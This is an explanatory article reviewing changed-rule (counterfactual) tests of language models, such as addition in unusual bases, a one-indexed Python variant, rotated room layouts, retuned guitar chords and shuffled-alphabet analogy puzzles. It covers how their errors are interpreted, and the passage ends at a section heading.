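# Changed-Rule Tests: Whether AI Models Follow Stated Rules or Familiar Defaults

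## What a changed-rule test is and how its errors are read

A changed-rule test measures whether a language model follows a rule stated in its prompt when that rule contradicts the task's usual convention. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict which words come next, and the prompt is the text a user gives it. Training leaves the model with priors, which are expectations it has before it takes the prompt into account. For instance, most written arithmetic is in base ten, so a model given "27+62" will lean towards 89.

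To build a changed-rule test, researchers take a task that models already do well, change one convention and state the change in the prompt. The usual convention, such as base ten in arithmetic or the standard starting position in chess, is the default. The altered task is the changed-rule version, which researchers usually call a counterfactual variant. A model that has learned a general procedure for addition should add about as well in another base as in base ten, while a model that has mainly learned the answers to base-ten sums should do worse in the other base.

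### Notation and a worked example

Most of this research fits a notation from Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, who compared default and changed versions of eleven tasks. A task is a function f that maps an input x to an output y under a set of conditions w:

f_w(x) = y

For addition, f is the operation of adding, x is a pair of numerals, and w includes the number base. A changed-rule test alters w and keeps f the same. One part of the prompt describes the task and the input, and the other describes the conditions. In the arithmetic prompts, the second part names the base and lists its digits. The model's answer is roughly the output with the highest probability under the model, given both parts.

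The conference version of the paper, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), illustrates this with 27+62, which is 89 in base ten and 100 in base nine. Base nine uses the digits 0 to 8, so when a column adds up to nine or more, one subtracts nine and carries 1. In the right-hand column, 7+2 makes nine, which leaves 0 and carries 1. In the left-hand column, 2+6 plus the carried 1 also makes nine, so the result is 100. Converting to base ten confirms this. In base nine, 27 means 2×9+7 = 25 and 62 means 6×9+2 = 56. Their sum is 81, or nine squared, which is written 100 in base nine.

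The sum 25+36 is 61 in base ten. In base nine, 5+6 is eleven, which is one nine plus two, so we write 2 and carry 1, and the answer is 62.

In 23+14, neither column reaches nine, so the answer is 37 in both base nine and base ten. A model that ignored the stated rule would still get it right, so testers should drop the item. Of the 5,184 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers in base nine, 1,260 add up without a carry, so a model that always added in base ten would score about 24% on an unscreened set. Wu and colleagues used only sums whose answers in the changed base differ from those in base ten.

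### Three ways to get the answer wrong

A model can fail a changed-rule item because it misses the rule, understands the rule but does not apply it, or applies the rule and miscalculates. Accuracy scores do not distinguish these errors, which have different remedies. A clearer prompt may help a model that missed the rule but will do little for one that miscalculates.

The wrong answers themselves carry more information. The default answer is the one that would be right if nobody had changed the rule, which for 27+62 is 89. A model that writes 89 has almost certainly added in base ten. Other wrong answers suggest other routes:

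| Answer to 27+62 in base nine | Likely route |
|---|---|
| 100 | Correct |
| 89 | Added in base ten throughout (the default answer) |
| 90 | Carried correctly from the right-hand column, then wrote a 9, a digit base nine does not have |
| 81 | Converted to base ten, added correctly, never converted back |
| 101 | Probably a slip in calculation |

Miscalculation also produces recognizable errors that have nothing to do with the base. *AI-rithmetic* (2026), a study of models' errors in adding long numbers, describes carrying errors and misalignment errors, in which the answer matches the sum of the two numbers with one shifted by some digits. Some models also produced "runaway" answers at least 50% longer than the true sum. A tester who finds such errors under a changed rule has good reason to suspect miscalculation.

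A model may give the default answer, 89, either because it missed the rule or because it understood the rule and lapsed. To tell these cases apart, Wu and colleagues use a comprehension check, an easier question asked with the same statement of the rule to test whether the model has understood it. For number bases, they ask which number comes next. After 18, the answer is 20 in base nine and 19 in base ten.

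The check has 200 questions per base. Half use numbers that end in the highest digit, where the model must carry, and half use numbers that end in 0, where it must not. The numbers ending in 0 have the same successor in bases nine and ten, so a model that counted in base ten throughout would score 50% on the base-nine check. Among the 2023 models, Claude 1.3 scored 47.5% and PaLM 2 scored 53.5%, about what counting in base ten would give, and both got fewer than 1% of the base-nine sums right when prompted to reason step by step. GPT-4 scored 90%, so it must have got at least 80 of the 100 carrying questions right. Yet with the same step-by-step prompt it solved only 38.6% of the base-nine sums, against 98.2% in base ten. Most of GPT-4's errors on the sums therefore seem to have come after it had understood the rule. The accuracy figures don't show how many of those errors were base-ten answers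 and how many were bad arithmetic, but the team released the models' responses, so anyone can count them.

The check is rough. Wu and colleagues call its design heuristic because they rely on intuition to decide which questions are simpler. A model may also pass the check but stop applying the rule partway through a sum.

Reading the model's working is slower but sometimes shows more clearly why it made an error. Zhu, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Learn Rules*, checked GPT-4's base-sixteen sums by hand and traced 81% of the errors to incorrect rules. They define a rule as a reusable step, such as the sum of two single digits, so an incorrect rule can reflect either of two failures, a base-ten habit or a slip. Their evidence on GPT-3.5, an older model, is easier to interpret because that model kept using mostly decimal rules even when the prompt supplied better ones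 that GPT-4 had worked out. They also found that models given no worked examples tended to convert the numbers to decimal, add them and convert back. This method follows the rule, but the extra multiplications and divisions give the model more chances to slip.

### The gap and the default-answer share

Two measures summarize the results. The gap is accuracy on the default version minus accuracy on the changed-rule version. For GPT-4 in base nine, it was 98.2 − 38.6, or 59.6 percentage points. The default-answer share is the fraction of wrong answers on the changed-rule version that are default answers.

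To see why one needs both, suppose two models each answer 100 sums in base ten and 100 screened sums in base nine.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in base ten | 98 | 98 |
| Correct in base nine | 60 | 60 |
| Default answers in base nine | 36 | 4 |
| Other wrong answers in base nine | 4 | 36 |
| Gap | 38 points | 38 points |
| Default-answer share | 90% | 10% |

The two models have the same accuracy and the same gap, but they make different errors. Model A mostly keeps adding in base ten, while Model B has switched to base nine but makes mistakes in it. A calculator that can work in base nine would probably fix Model B's errors, but it wouldn't help Model A if the model left it set to base ten. The comprehension check helps explain Model A's errors. A high score suggests that the model understood the rule but didn't use it, while a score near 50% suggests that it never understood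 the rule.

Some of the best recent data of this kind come from image tests, where the familiar default conflicts with a picture rather than a stated rule. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on pairs of pictures, one normal and one with an unusual count, such as a rabbit with four ears, and asked them to count the feature in question. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, mostly ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Their average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people stayed above 97% on both. On the altered pictures, 39.1% of the models' answers gave the normal count and 11.4% gave some other wrong number, so the default-answer share of errors was 77%.

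The researchers argue that weak counting would have scattered the errors over many numbers, which seems right. The share giving the normal count was still about 74% when the models had to supply the number themselves, so the pattern does not depend on a multiple-choice format that lists the normal count. The study also shows that a score on normal pictures reveals little by itself. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the altered ones, well below the smaller open model Gemma-4-31B at 64.6%.

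Published figures are not always comparable, because some researchers divide the number of default answers by all answers instead of by wrong answers. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) report a "bias rate" of 75.70%, which is the share of all answers from five 2025 models that matched the expected default. Average accuracy was 17.05%, so the default-answer share was about 91% of wrong answers. Vo, Dang and colleagues also checked beforehand that the models could identify and count the unaltered subjects, which all five did perfectly. Without that check, a low score on a logo with an extra stripe might only mean that the model did not know the logo.

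The default-answer share can count an off-by-one slip as a base-ten answer. In base nine, whenever the right-hand column adds up to ten or more and the left-hand column does not carry, the correct answer is exactly one higher than the default answer, as with 62 and 61 for 25+36. Items like 27+62 are safer because their two answers are far apart. The share can also miss errors influenced by base ten, such as an answer of 90 to 27+62, which does not count as a default answer. It also becomes unstable as models improve, since a model that gets 97 out of 100 items correct has a share calculated from only three errors.

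The gap isolates the effect of the changed rule only if the two versions are equally hard, which is the main point in dispute when researchers read a gap as evidence of memorization.

### What these tests leave out

The word "counterfactual" can cause confusion because it also describes causal "what if" questions, which ask how a particular past event would have turned out had something been different. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in dividing such questions into three steps: infer the hidden facts from what happened (abduction), change one thing (intervention), and work out the result (prediction). For example, suppose three trays of food at $10 each came to $35 because of an unstated flat fee. To work out that five trays would have cost $55, one first has to infer the $5 fee.

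A base-nine sum has no hidden values, so the solver changes the base as instructed and computes forward, with no need for abduction (inferring hidden values from what is observed). Vashishtha and colleagues therefore object to calling such altered problems counterfactual, though they grant that many of the researchers who build them never meant the word in its causal sense. Wu and colleagues informally describe their own changes as interventions. When Vashishtha and colleagues hid a value that the same program had previously disclosed, accuracy fell by 25–40% for strong models of 2025 such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Success at one kind of question is therefore weak evidence of success at the other.

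Open-ended "what if" questions resemble changed-rule tests even less. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) reports that six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were far from perfect at tracing the long-run consequences of a hypothetical change. Such questions usually have no single default answer to look for among the errors, so the method of reading errors described above does not apply.

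Changed-rule tests also differ from checks for leaked test items, meaning questions that were already in a model's training data. The usual check is to write fresh questions of the same kind, which in the notation means a new x under the same w. A model with a sound general method for base-ten addition will pass that check on sums it has never seen, but may still fail in base nine. A changed rule needs to differ from the default, but it doesn't have to be new to the model. Wu and colleagues say that base-nine addition is not new and that they do not try to guarantee its absence from training data.

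In a base-nine prompt, the change is announced, meaning the model is told about it. The model has to infer an unannounced change from feedback, such as when an action that used to succeed starts to fail.

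## Default and changed versions of the same task compared

*Reasoning or Reciting?* set the pattern for tests with announced changes. Wu and colleagues gave eleven tasks to four commercial models of 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Google's PaLM 2 (the second-largest version, because Google did not offer the largest to the public). They also tried open models but dropped them because they followed instructions so poorly that their answers were often unreadable. All four commercial models are now old, so their scores are of historical interest.

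Each model answered most questions twice, once from a plain prompt and once with "Let's think step by step" added. Neither prompt contained worked examples. Each kind of task also had a comprehension check, which the model answered either separately, as with the next-number questions in arithmetic, or in the same response as the main question. Combining them rules out the possibility that the model understood the rule in one response but missed it in another.

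### Addition in five bases

For each base, Wu and colleagues drew 1,000 sums of two-digit numbers. The table gives the percentage correct, first with the plain prompt and then with the step-by-step prompt.

| Model (2023) | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.3 / 60.2 | 23.4 / 38.6 | 100.0 / 98.2 | 38.4 / 56.5 | 63.0 / 74.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.3 / 12.6 | 6.6 / 9.8 | 100.0 / 99.0 | 3.8 / 2.7 | 17.7 / 17.7 |
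| Claude 1.3 | 22.3 / 1.4 | 0.2 / 0.9 | 99.8 / 98.7 | 6.6 / 4.0 | 32.4 / 6.6 |
| PaLM 2 | 6.4 / 1.1 | 2.2 / 0.6 | 98.7 / 82.2 | 3.4 / 0.5 | 23.4 / 1.2 |

With the plain prompt, all four models scored between 98.7% and 100% on ordinary base-ten addition, so their scores barely differed. In base eight, their scores ranged from 6.4% to 82.3%.

GPT-3.5 showed the clearest gap between understanding the rule and applying it. In base eight, it passed the comprehension check 96.5% of the time, usually identifying 20 as the number after 17, but it got at most 12.6% of the sums right.

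Step-by-step prompting had mixed effects. It raised GPT-4's accuracy in bases 9, 11 and 16 but lowered it by 22 points in base 8, and it lowered Claude 1.3's accuracy in base 16 from 32.4% to 6.6%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the instruction may lead a model to treat an easy task as a hard one, or that the model may have memorized answers without learning how to derive them, so that working through the steps only adds chances for error. The second explanation fits Claude 1.3 fairly well, since its losses came mostly in bases 8 and 16, which are common in training text because programmers use them, but it doesn't fit GPT-4's gain in base 16.

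### A programming language that counts from one

The programming language Python numbers list items from zero, so the item at position 1 is the second one. Wu and colleagues invented ThonPy, a language that is the same as Python except that it numbers list items from one. In their prompt, they described the change in a paragraph and added about a dozen short examples.

One test program adds up the even numbers at odd positions in a list. Given the list [4, 88], it prints 88 in Python, where position 1 is the second item, and 4 in ThonPy, where position 1 is the first. A programmer can't adjust for the difference by subtracting one from every position, because dictionaries (lists of labelled entries) and negative positions work the same way in both languages.

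The first of two tasks was to predict what a program prints. The team kept only the 113 test cases whose output differs between Python and ThonPy. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 fell from 73.5% in Python to 24.8% in ThonPy, GPT-3.5 from 54.0% to 10.6%, and Claude 1.3 from 36.3% to 6.2%. The comprehension check used one-line programs, such as one that prints the item at position 4 of "qrstu". GPT-4 got 90.9% of these right, so it probably understood the rule in most of the longer programs it got wrong. GPT-3.5 got 25.9% and Claude 1.3 got 37.3%, and it is hard to say whether they missed the rule or failed to apply it. This check also separates understanding from execution less well than the arithmetic one, because a model has to run a little code to pass it.

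The second task was to write programs for HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming problems. On the 53 problems where the reference solution in Python fails under the new numbering, GPT-4's first-attempt success rate fell from 82.5% to 40.5%. The other three models' success rates also fell by more than half, with PaLM 2's dropping from 29.2% to 7.4%.

Over all 164 problems, GPT-4 fell only from 87.4% to 68.2%, because including problems that the change does not affect makes the gap look smaller. Subtracting the affected problems from the total implies a drop from about 90% to about 81% on the other 111, where the reference solution works in either language. A model that ignored the new rule and wrote something like the reference solution would have scored the same on those problems in both versions. Some of the drop therefore seems to come from failed attempts to follow the rule,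 or from the longer and stranger prompt.

### Rooms with swapped and rotated axes

For the spatial task, the model had to lay out a room. A typical prompt put a microwave on the south side, a fridge on the west and a coffee machine on the north, and asked for coordinates. By default north is (0, −1), which is the top of the picture, because most image software counts downwards from the top edge. In one rotated version north is (−1, 0), so the coffee machine belongs on the left. The answer counted as correct only if all three objects were in the right places. These are the percentages for 100 rooms with step-by-step prompting:

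| Model (2023) | Default | North–south swapped | East–west swapped | Rotated 90° | Rotated 180° | Rotated 270° | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98 | 71 | 23 | 24 | 9 | 13 | 13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 82 | 66 | 36 | 27 | 29 | 22 | 22 |
| Claude 1.3 | 85 | 50 | 71 | 30 | 49 | 11 | 39 |
| PaLM 2 | 84 | 95 | 80 | 38 | 91 | 38 | 54 |

GPT-4 scored 9% in rooms rotated by 180 degrees, below the roughly 17% expected from random placement. This points to a consistent error rather than random mistakes. Keeping the usual map would produce that error, since it puts every object on the wrong side.

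GPT-4 also passed the comprehension check every time. The check asked it to write down the four directions in the same answer as the layout, so it recorded the new directions correctly and then placed objects as if it had not. Passing the check is limited evidence of understanding, because the prompt lists the directions and a model can copy them.

GPT-4 did best in the default room, but its performance dropped the most in the altered ones. PaLM 2 did better in two of the altered rooms than in the default one. Wu and colleagues think differences in training data are the obvious explanation for this odd pattern. They also mention earlier findings that larger models can rely more on memorized text when a task contradicts it, and so do worse than smaller ones.

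### Chords on retuned strings

A guitar chord is a set of notes, and a fingering lists the fret to press on each string. E minor consists of the notes E, G and B. In standard tuning, E-A-D-G-B-E, the usual fingering is the second fret on the A and D strings with the other strings open, which gives E-B-E-G-B-E. If someone retunes the A string to C and the D string to F, the same fingering gives E-D-G-G-B-E, and the D does not belong in the chord. One solution is not to play the string now tuned to C.

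Wu and colleagues asked for 120 guitar chords in each of six tunings and accepted any fingering that produced all the notes of the chord and no others. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 got 47.5% right in the standard tuning. It got 22.5% in "drop D", a popular alternative that lowers the bottom string from E to D. It got 18.3% when the A string became a B, and 7.5% when it became a C. When both the A and D strings were retuned, as in the example above, it got 1.7%, or two chords out of 120. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 named the notes on the retuned strings perfectly in every tuning, but it still found only 10% of the chords in the hardest one.

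The Claude 1.3 and PaLM 2 results are of little use for this comparison because both models did very poorly even on the standard guitar. PaLM 2 found only one chord in 120, so its score could barely fall on the changed version.

The same team's ukulele results show that the gap between default and changed versions can shrink partly because a model gets worse at the default. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 scored 39.8% in the standard tuning and 1.9% with the first string raised from G to A. With the step-by-step prompt, it scored 20.4% and 16.7%. The gap shrank from 38 percentage points to 4, and about half of that reduction came from the lower score in the standard tuning.

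### The remaining tasks

Two of the other six tasks are games, chess and the card game SET. GPT-4's scores on the remaining four, with the step-by-step prompt, were as follows:

| Task | What changed | Default (%) | Changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the main subject and verb of a sentence | English with a different word order | 76 | 66–70 |
| Decide whether a conclusion follows from premises | Premises that contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 |
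| Draw an object by writing code | Object upside down or rotated | 86 | 47–52 |
| Name a given note of a famous tune | A key other than C major | 64.3 | 44.9 |

In the drawing task, human judges decided whether each picture showed the right object and, for objects with a normal way up, whether it was in the correct orientation. For these objects, such as a house, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 21.3% when it was told to rotate the drawing by 90 degrees. For objects with no normal way up, such as a ball, it fell only from 76.2% to 69.8%. GPT-4 could evidently still draw, and much of the loss came from pictures it left upright. Some of the pictures it did turn were cruder than the normal versions.

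GPT-4's 98.8% score on the default version of the logic task probably overstates its ability to reason from premises. Wu and colleagues rewrote 81 problems by hand, choosing ones whose premises GPT-4 already judged true and whose answers matched its judgment of the conclusion, so common sense alone gives the right answer. The changed version may also be too easy. If the team replaces "dogs" with "headphones" throughout a problem, a model can change the word back and solve the familiar version.

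### Common changes and small changes

Bases 9 and 11 are closer to ten than 8 and 16 are, but they appear less often in writing. In the main results, all four models did better in bases 8 and 16, so familiarity mattered more than closeness to ten for two-digit addition. Wu and colleagues see the same effect in the room task, where swapping north and south usually did the least harm. That swap makes the vertical axis point upwards, as it does in several popular plotting programs.

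They also cite drop D, the altered guitar tuning on which GPT-4 did best. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 got 27 chords right in drop D and 22 in the tuning with a B string, which also moves one string by the same distance. With the step-by-step prompt, it got 31 and 29. These differences are too small to be strong evidence. The arithmetic results are better evidence because they cover 1,000 sums in each base and show the same ordering in four models.

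Closeness to the default mattered in other tasks. Apart from drop D, guitar and ukulele scores generally fell as the tuning moved further from standard. To test this more finely on the logic problems, the team asked each model whether it believed the premises and conclusions of 1,204 problems in their original wording, then used a regression to see whether those beliefs predicted its success.

If a model reasons only from the text it is given, its beliefs should not affect how well it does. All four models did better when they believed more of the premises, and worse when they thought more of them were false or uncertain. They also did better when the correct answer matched what they already thought of the conclusion, which suggests that they sometimes judged the conclusion without following the argument.

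### Longer numbers

Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on longer sums, with step-by-step prompting. When the numbers being added went from two digits to four, its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base ten and by more than half in all the other bases tested. They took this as a sign of memorization, reasoning that extra length should reduce accuracy only a little if the model remembers the answers, and more if it has to work them out.

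At least part of the difference has a simpler explanation. Suppose GPT-4 remembers no sums and has a fixed chance of getting each column right in a given base. A four-digit sum has twice as many columns as a two-digit sum, so GPT-4's accuracy on four-digit sums should be roughly the square of its accuracy on two-digit sums. Squaring barely lowers an accuracy near 100%, but it cuts an accuracy near 50% roughly in half.

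| GPT-4 (2023) | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Four digits, if columns fail independently | 36 | 15 | 96 | 32 | 55 |
| Four digits, actual | 24.0 | 14.6 | 83.4 | 8.9 | 9.1 |

On this assumption, GPT-4 should add most accurately in base ten even without memorizing whole sums. It can't have memorized whole four-digit sums, since there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers. But it may have learned a reliable table of single-digit sums and a habit of carrying at ten from so much decimal text.

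The base-sixteen result is harder to explain by slips alone, which would have left GPT-4 with a score of about 55%. It scored 9.1%, no better than in base eleven and worse than in base nine, so its advantage in base sixteen disappeared when the numbers were long. GPT-4 may have seen many short base-sixteen sums and remembered some of them, which would support the memorization reading. Another possibility is that it lost track of digits written as letters, which would also lower its score in base eleven.

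### Worked examples

The team then put up to 16 worked examples in front of the question. Each went through a sum in the relevant base column by column, saying what to write and what to carry. These are GPT-4's scores on two-digit sums:

| Worked examples | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
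| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
| 8 | 99.7 | 85.8 | 100.0 | 79.6 | 83.5 |
| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

The gap closed completely in base eight, and a single example closed nearly all of it. GPT-4 must already have been able to add in base eight, but the original prompt did not elicit this ability. A large gap on a prompt without examples is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the ability.

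A gap of 11 to 13 points remained in the other three bases. Wu and colleagues say that the improvement levels off towards 16 examples and conclude that more examples are unlikely to remove the gap. That is plausible for base nine, where going from 8 examples to 16 added less than 3 points. It is less clear that GPT-4 had reached its limit in base eleven, where the same step added more than 7 points.

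Giving GPT-4 one example made it much worse in bases 11 and 16. The team guesses that this is related to letter digits, which only these two of the tested bases use. With 16 examples, GPT-4 did as well in base 9 as in base 16, so base 16's familiarity no longer gave it an advantage.

### Why the authors see both reasoning and recall

In most tasks, GPT-4 did clearly better than guessing under the changed rule, whereas a model that only recited would fail almost completely. Its scores on the two versions also tended to be correlated. The chord types it handled well on a standard guitar were generally easier for it on a retuned one, and the tune notes it often missed in C major were often wrong in other keys. Across most tasks, models that did better on the default version also did better on the changed one, with the room task as the main exception. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that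 some skill carries over, though they note that a correlation need not be causal. They also conclude that ordinary benchmarks remain useful for predicting how a model will do under altered conditions.

If the skill were fully general, scores on the default and changed versions would differ little or not at all. "Reasoning or Reciting?" therefore concludes that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum and that one model can do both. When adding in base eight, for example, GPT-4 may know how to carry, have memorized some sums, and sometimes lapse into base ten.

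They considered the objection that people also do worse under unfamiliar rules. They replied that people may slip when short of time but can usually get the right answer if they have time to think and revise. This is a hypothesis, since they did not give the changed tasks to people. It suggests testing the models with more time as well. The 16 worked examples were a step in that direction, and reasoning models go further by writing a long chain of intermediate steps before answering.

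### Results on newer models

No full rerun of the eleven tasks on models from 2025 or 2026 has turned up, so there are no current figures to compare with the 2023 gaps. Several newer studies overlap with parts of this work, mostly with small models.

For logic, the nearest comparison is *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), which tested two models trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards correct answers. When the problems contradicted known facts, the score of the model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and the score of the model with 3 billion fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. These drops of 34 and 28 points are larger than GPT-4's 16-point drop on the 2023 logic task, but the problems were different and both models are small. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) also tested logic in invented worlds, using models that included GPT-4o and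 the reasoning model o3-mini. On its syllogisms, step-by-step prompting always worked better than asking for a direct answer, while worked examples did not help some models.

The addition task has had more use. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) includes sums in bases 8 and 16 among its test items. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) came closest to a rerun in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, where they gave the original addition prompt to small reasoning models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger ones.

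One of these models, with 8 billion parameters, had to add 66 and 50 in base seven. The correct answer is 146. The model worked out that 6+5 makes eleven, which is one seven and four left over, and noted that it should write 4 and carry 1. It then gave the answer as 116, the base-ten sum. A comprehension check would not have caught this error, because the model had stated the rule and applied it correctly a line earlier.

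Nguyen and colleagues then made the model begin its reasoning with the word "Okay", which tends to trigger a longer style of reasoning in which these models recheck their steps. The same model now converted the numbers to base ten and back, and also added them directly in base seven. Both methods gave the same result, and the model answered 146. Across their altered arithmetic questions, forcing the longer style raised accuracy by up to 60%. Without the forced opening, the models mostly used the short style.

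So part of the gap in these models depends on whether they start checking their work. But more checking isn't always better. With the same opening word, a smaller model reasoned its way to the wrong answer, naming Thessaloniki as the capital of Greece.

In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight open reasoning models, the largest being OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, on arithmetic in base seven and base ten with numbers of one to ten digits. Each model had 32 tries at every problem, and the base-seven prompt explained when to carry. Every model solved every base-ten addition problem at least once. In base-seven multiplication, an average of 40% of the problems remained unsolved after 32 tries.

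The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, got only 8% of three-digit base-seven additions right on its first try but solved 98% of them within 32 tries. If it had an 8% chance of solving each sum on each try, it would be expected to solve about 93% of them, so it seems to have been able to solve nearly all the sums, but unreliably. It never succeeded at base-seven multiplication with seven or more digits.

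Solving a problem once in 32 tries is much easier than getting it right in a single answer, as the models of 2023 had to, so these gaps can't be compared directly. None of these studies tested the strongest commercial models of 2026, so the figures aren't direct evidence about them either. GPT-4 reached 87–89% in the three harder bases with 16 examples in 2023, and it would be surprising if the best current models still missed many two-digit sums. There is much less evidence about how they would handle retuned guitars and rotated rooms.

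## Whether a lower score shows reliance on memory or only a harder task

A model that adds well in base ten and badly in base nine may be relying on memorized base-ten arithmetic, or base nine may be harder. The gap in scores alone doesn't show which. Researchers have debated this question most fully for letter-string analogies, which are short puzzles about alphabetical order. Their debate also produced scores from people and from a model that could run code, two kinds of evidence that Wu and colleagues did not have for their eleven tasks.

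### The puzzle in two alphabets

If abc becomes abd, what should ijk become? The usual answer is ijl, because the last letter of abc moves forward one letter in the alphabet. But ijd is also defensible, under the rule "change the last letter to d", so these puzzles have a preferred answer rather than a single correct one.

For the changed-rule version, researchers print a new alphabet above the puzzle. Both sides of the dispute have used this one:

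xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

In this alphabet, t comes after z and c comes after i, so if bfz becomes bft, pdi should become pdc. A solver who found the rule but used the ordinary alphabet would write pdj, and one who just replaced the last letter with t would write pdt.

### GPT-3 against university students

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave 57 undergraduates and a 2022 version of GPT-3 puzzles in the ordinary alphabet. The puzzles used six kinds of change, including moving the last letter forwards, removing a repeated letter and sorting. In harder puzzles, the second string also had a different form, such as a reversed order, so the solver had to adapt the rule. GPT-3 had no training on the task and saw no worked examples.

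GPT-3's odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times the students' odds, and most of that gap came from the simplest puzzles. The types of puzzle that were hard for the students also tended to be hard for GPT-3, with a correlation of 0.7. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an "emergent" ability to reason by analogy, one that nobody had directly trained it for.

### The critics' shuffled alphabets

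Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that many web pages discuss letter-string puzzles, so GPT-3 might have learned from similar examples. They used the shuffled alphabet above and widened the step from one letter to two. GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10% on four of the six kinds of change. The accuracy of 121 undergraduates stayed close to its level on the ordinary puzzles. Webb saw the new puzzles before the students did and expected people to find them much harder too.

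GPT-3 still did well on sorting and on removing a repeated letter, which Hodel and West take as a sign that it could process the new alphabet. The removal puzzles are weak evidence of that, since a solver can delete one of two identical neighbouring letters without using the alphabet.

In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, and also built alphabets out of non-letter symbols. Across all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, 136 participants averaged 75.3%. GPT-3 averaged 48.8%, and the 2023 models GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 averaged 45.2% and 35.0%. People did about equally well in every alphabet, while the models did worse when letters were moved and worse still with symbols.

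A model could solve some of these puzzles correctly while still using the ordinary alphabet. In the team's sample prompt, b and u trade places, aucd becomes auce, and the model must change ijkl in the same way. The answer is ijkm in either alphabet. Such items make the drop in the models' scores look smaller, which works against the critics' case.

Lewis and Mitchell also read a sample of wrong answers. About 39% of people's errors followed another valid rule, such as the literal one, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. The models sometimes used the ordinary alphabet instead of the stated one. The published breakdown groups those answers with reversed strings and other mistakes, so it doesn't give their share of the errors.

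### The reply: GPT-4 with code

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the shuffled puzzles test counting as well as analogy. The solver has to work out how far apart two letters are in an unfamiliar list, and language models of the time counted badly. A model might therefore identify the analogy and still get the answer wrong.

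To test this, they gave the shuffled puzzles to a January 2024 version of GPT-4, with steps of one letter and of two. In one condition, it answered 600 puzzles without a code tool and had to give only the answer. In the other, it answered 120 puzzles and could reason at length and write and run code. The prompt did not suggest using code or mention letter positions. The researchers marked these longer answers by hand, and when GPT-4 declined to answer a puzzle, they reran it until they got an answer. They also recruited 196 people online, who solved six puzzles each.

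In one puzzle, qahv became qahm, and GPT-4 had to change kwbf in the same way. It wrote a program that listed the shuffled alphabet and looked up each letter's position. Because v was at position 15 and m was at position 17, GPT-4 replaced f with the letter two places after it and gave the correct answer, kwbt.

With code, GPT-4's accuracy did not differ significantly from people's. The team's error counts imply these scores:

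| Kind of change | Example in the ordinary alphabet | Correct with one-letter steps | Correct with two-letter steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the next letter | abcd → abcde | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Move the last letter forwards | abcd → abce | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Move the first letter back | bcde → acde | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Remove a repeated letter | abbcde → abcde | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Replace a letter that breaks the sequence | abcwe → abcde | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
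| Sort | adcbe → abcde | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

In total, GPT-4 answered 70 of 120 problems correctly, or 58%. The zeros look worse than they are, because 16 of those 20 answers followed another valid rule. Some sorting answers did too. When xklyw became xylkw, the intended rule was to put the letters in order, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. Of GPT-4's 50 errors, 23 followed a valid alternative rule, a slightly higher share than among people's errors.

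In the nine failures behind the 1 out of 10 score, GPT-4 assumed the step was one letter instead of using code to measure it. Webb and colleagues see this as further evidence of trouble with counting. It could also reflect a prior expectation, since alphabetical sequences usually advance one letter at a time.

In the 2024 comparison, GPT-4 with code also had room to reason, so its higher score may not have come from the code. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) addressed most of this problem in the published version of the reply. GPT-4 scored 21.7% without code. Step-by-step reasoning raised its score, but it still did worse than both people and the version with code. The code-equipped model scored 22.5% when told not to use its code tool. The team also asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, using distances of at most two places in either direction, and it was right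 only 10.8% of the time.

Hodel and West published their puzzles before the training cutoff for this version of GPT-4, so its training data could have included them. Webb and colleagues therefore ran one test using a new alphabet with code, and another using an older GPT-4 without code. Neither change made a significant difference.

### What the two sides have shown

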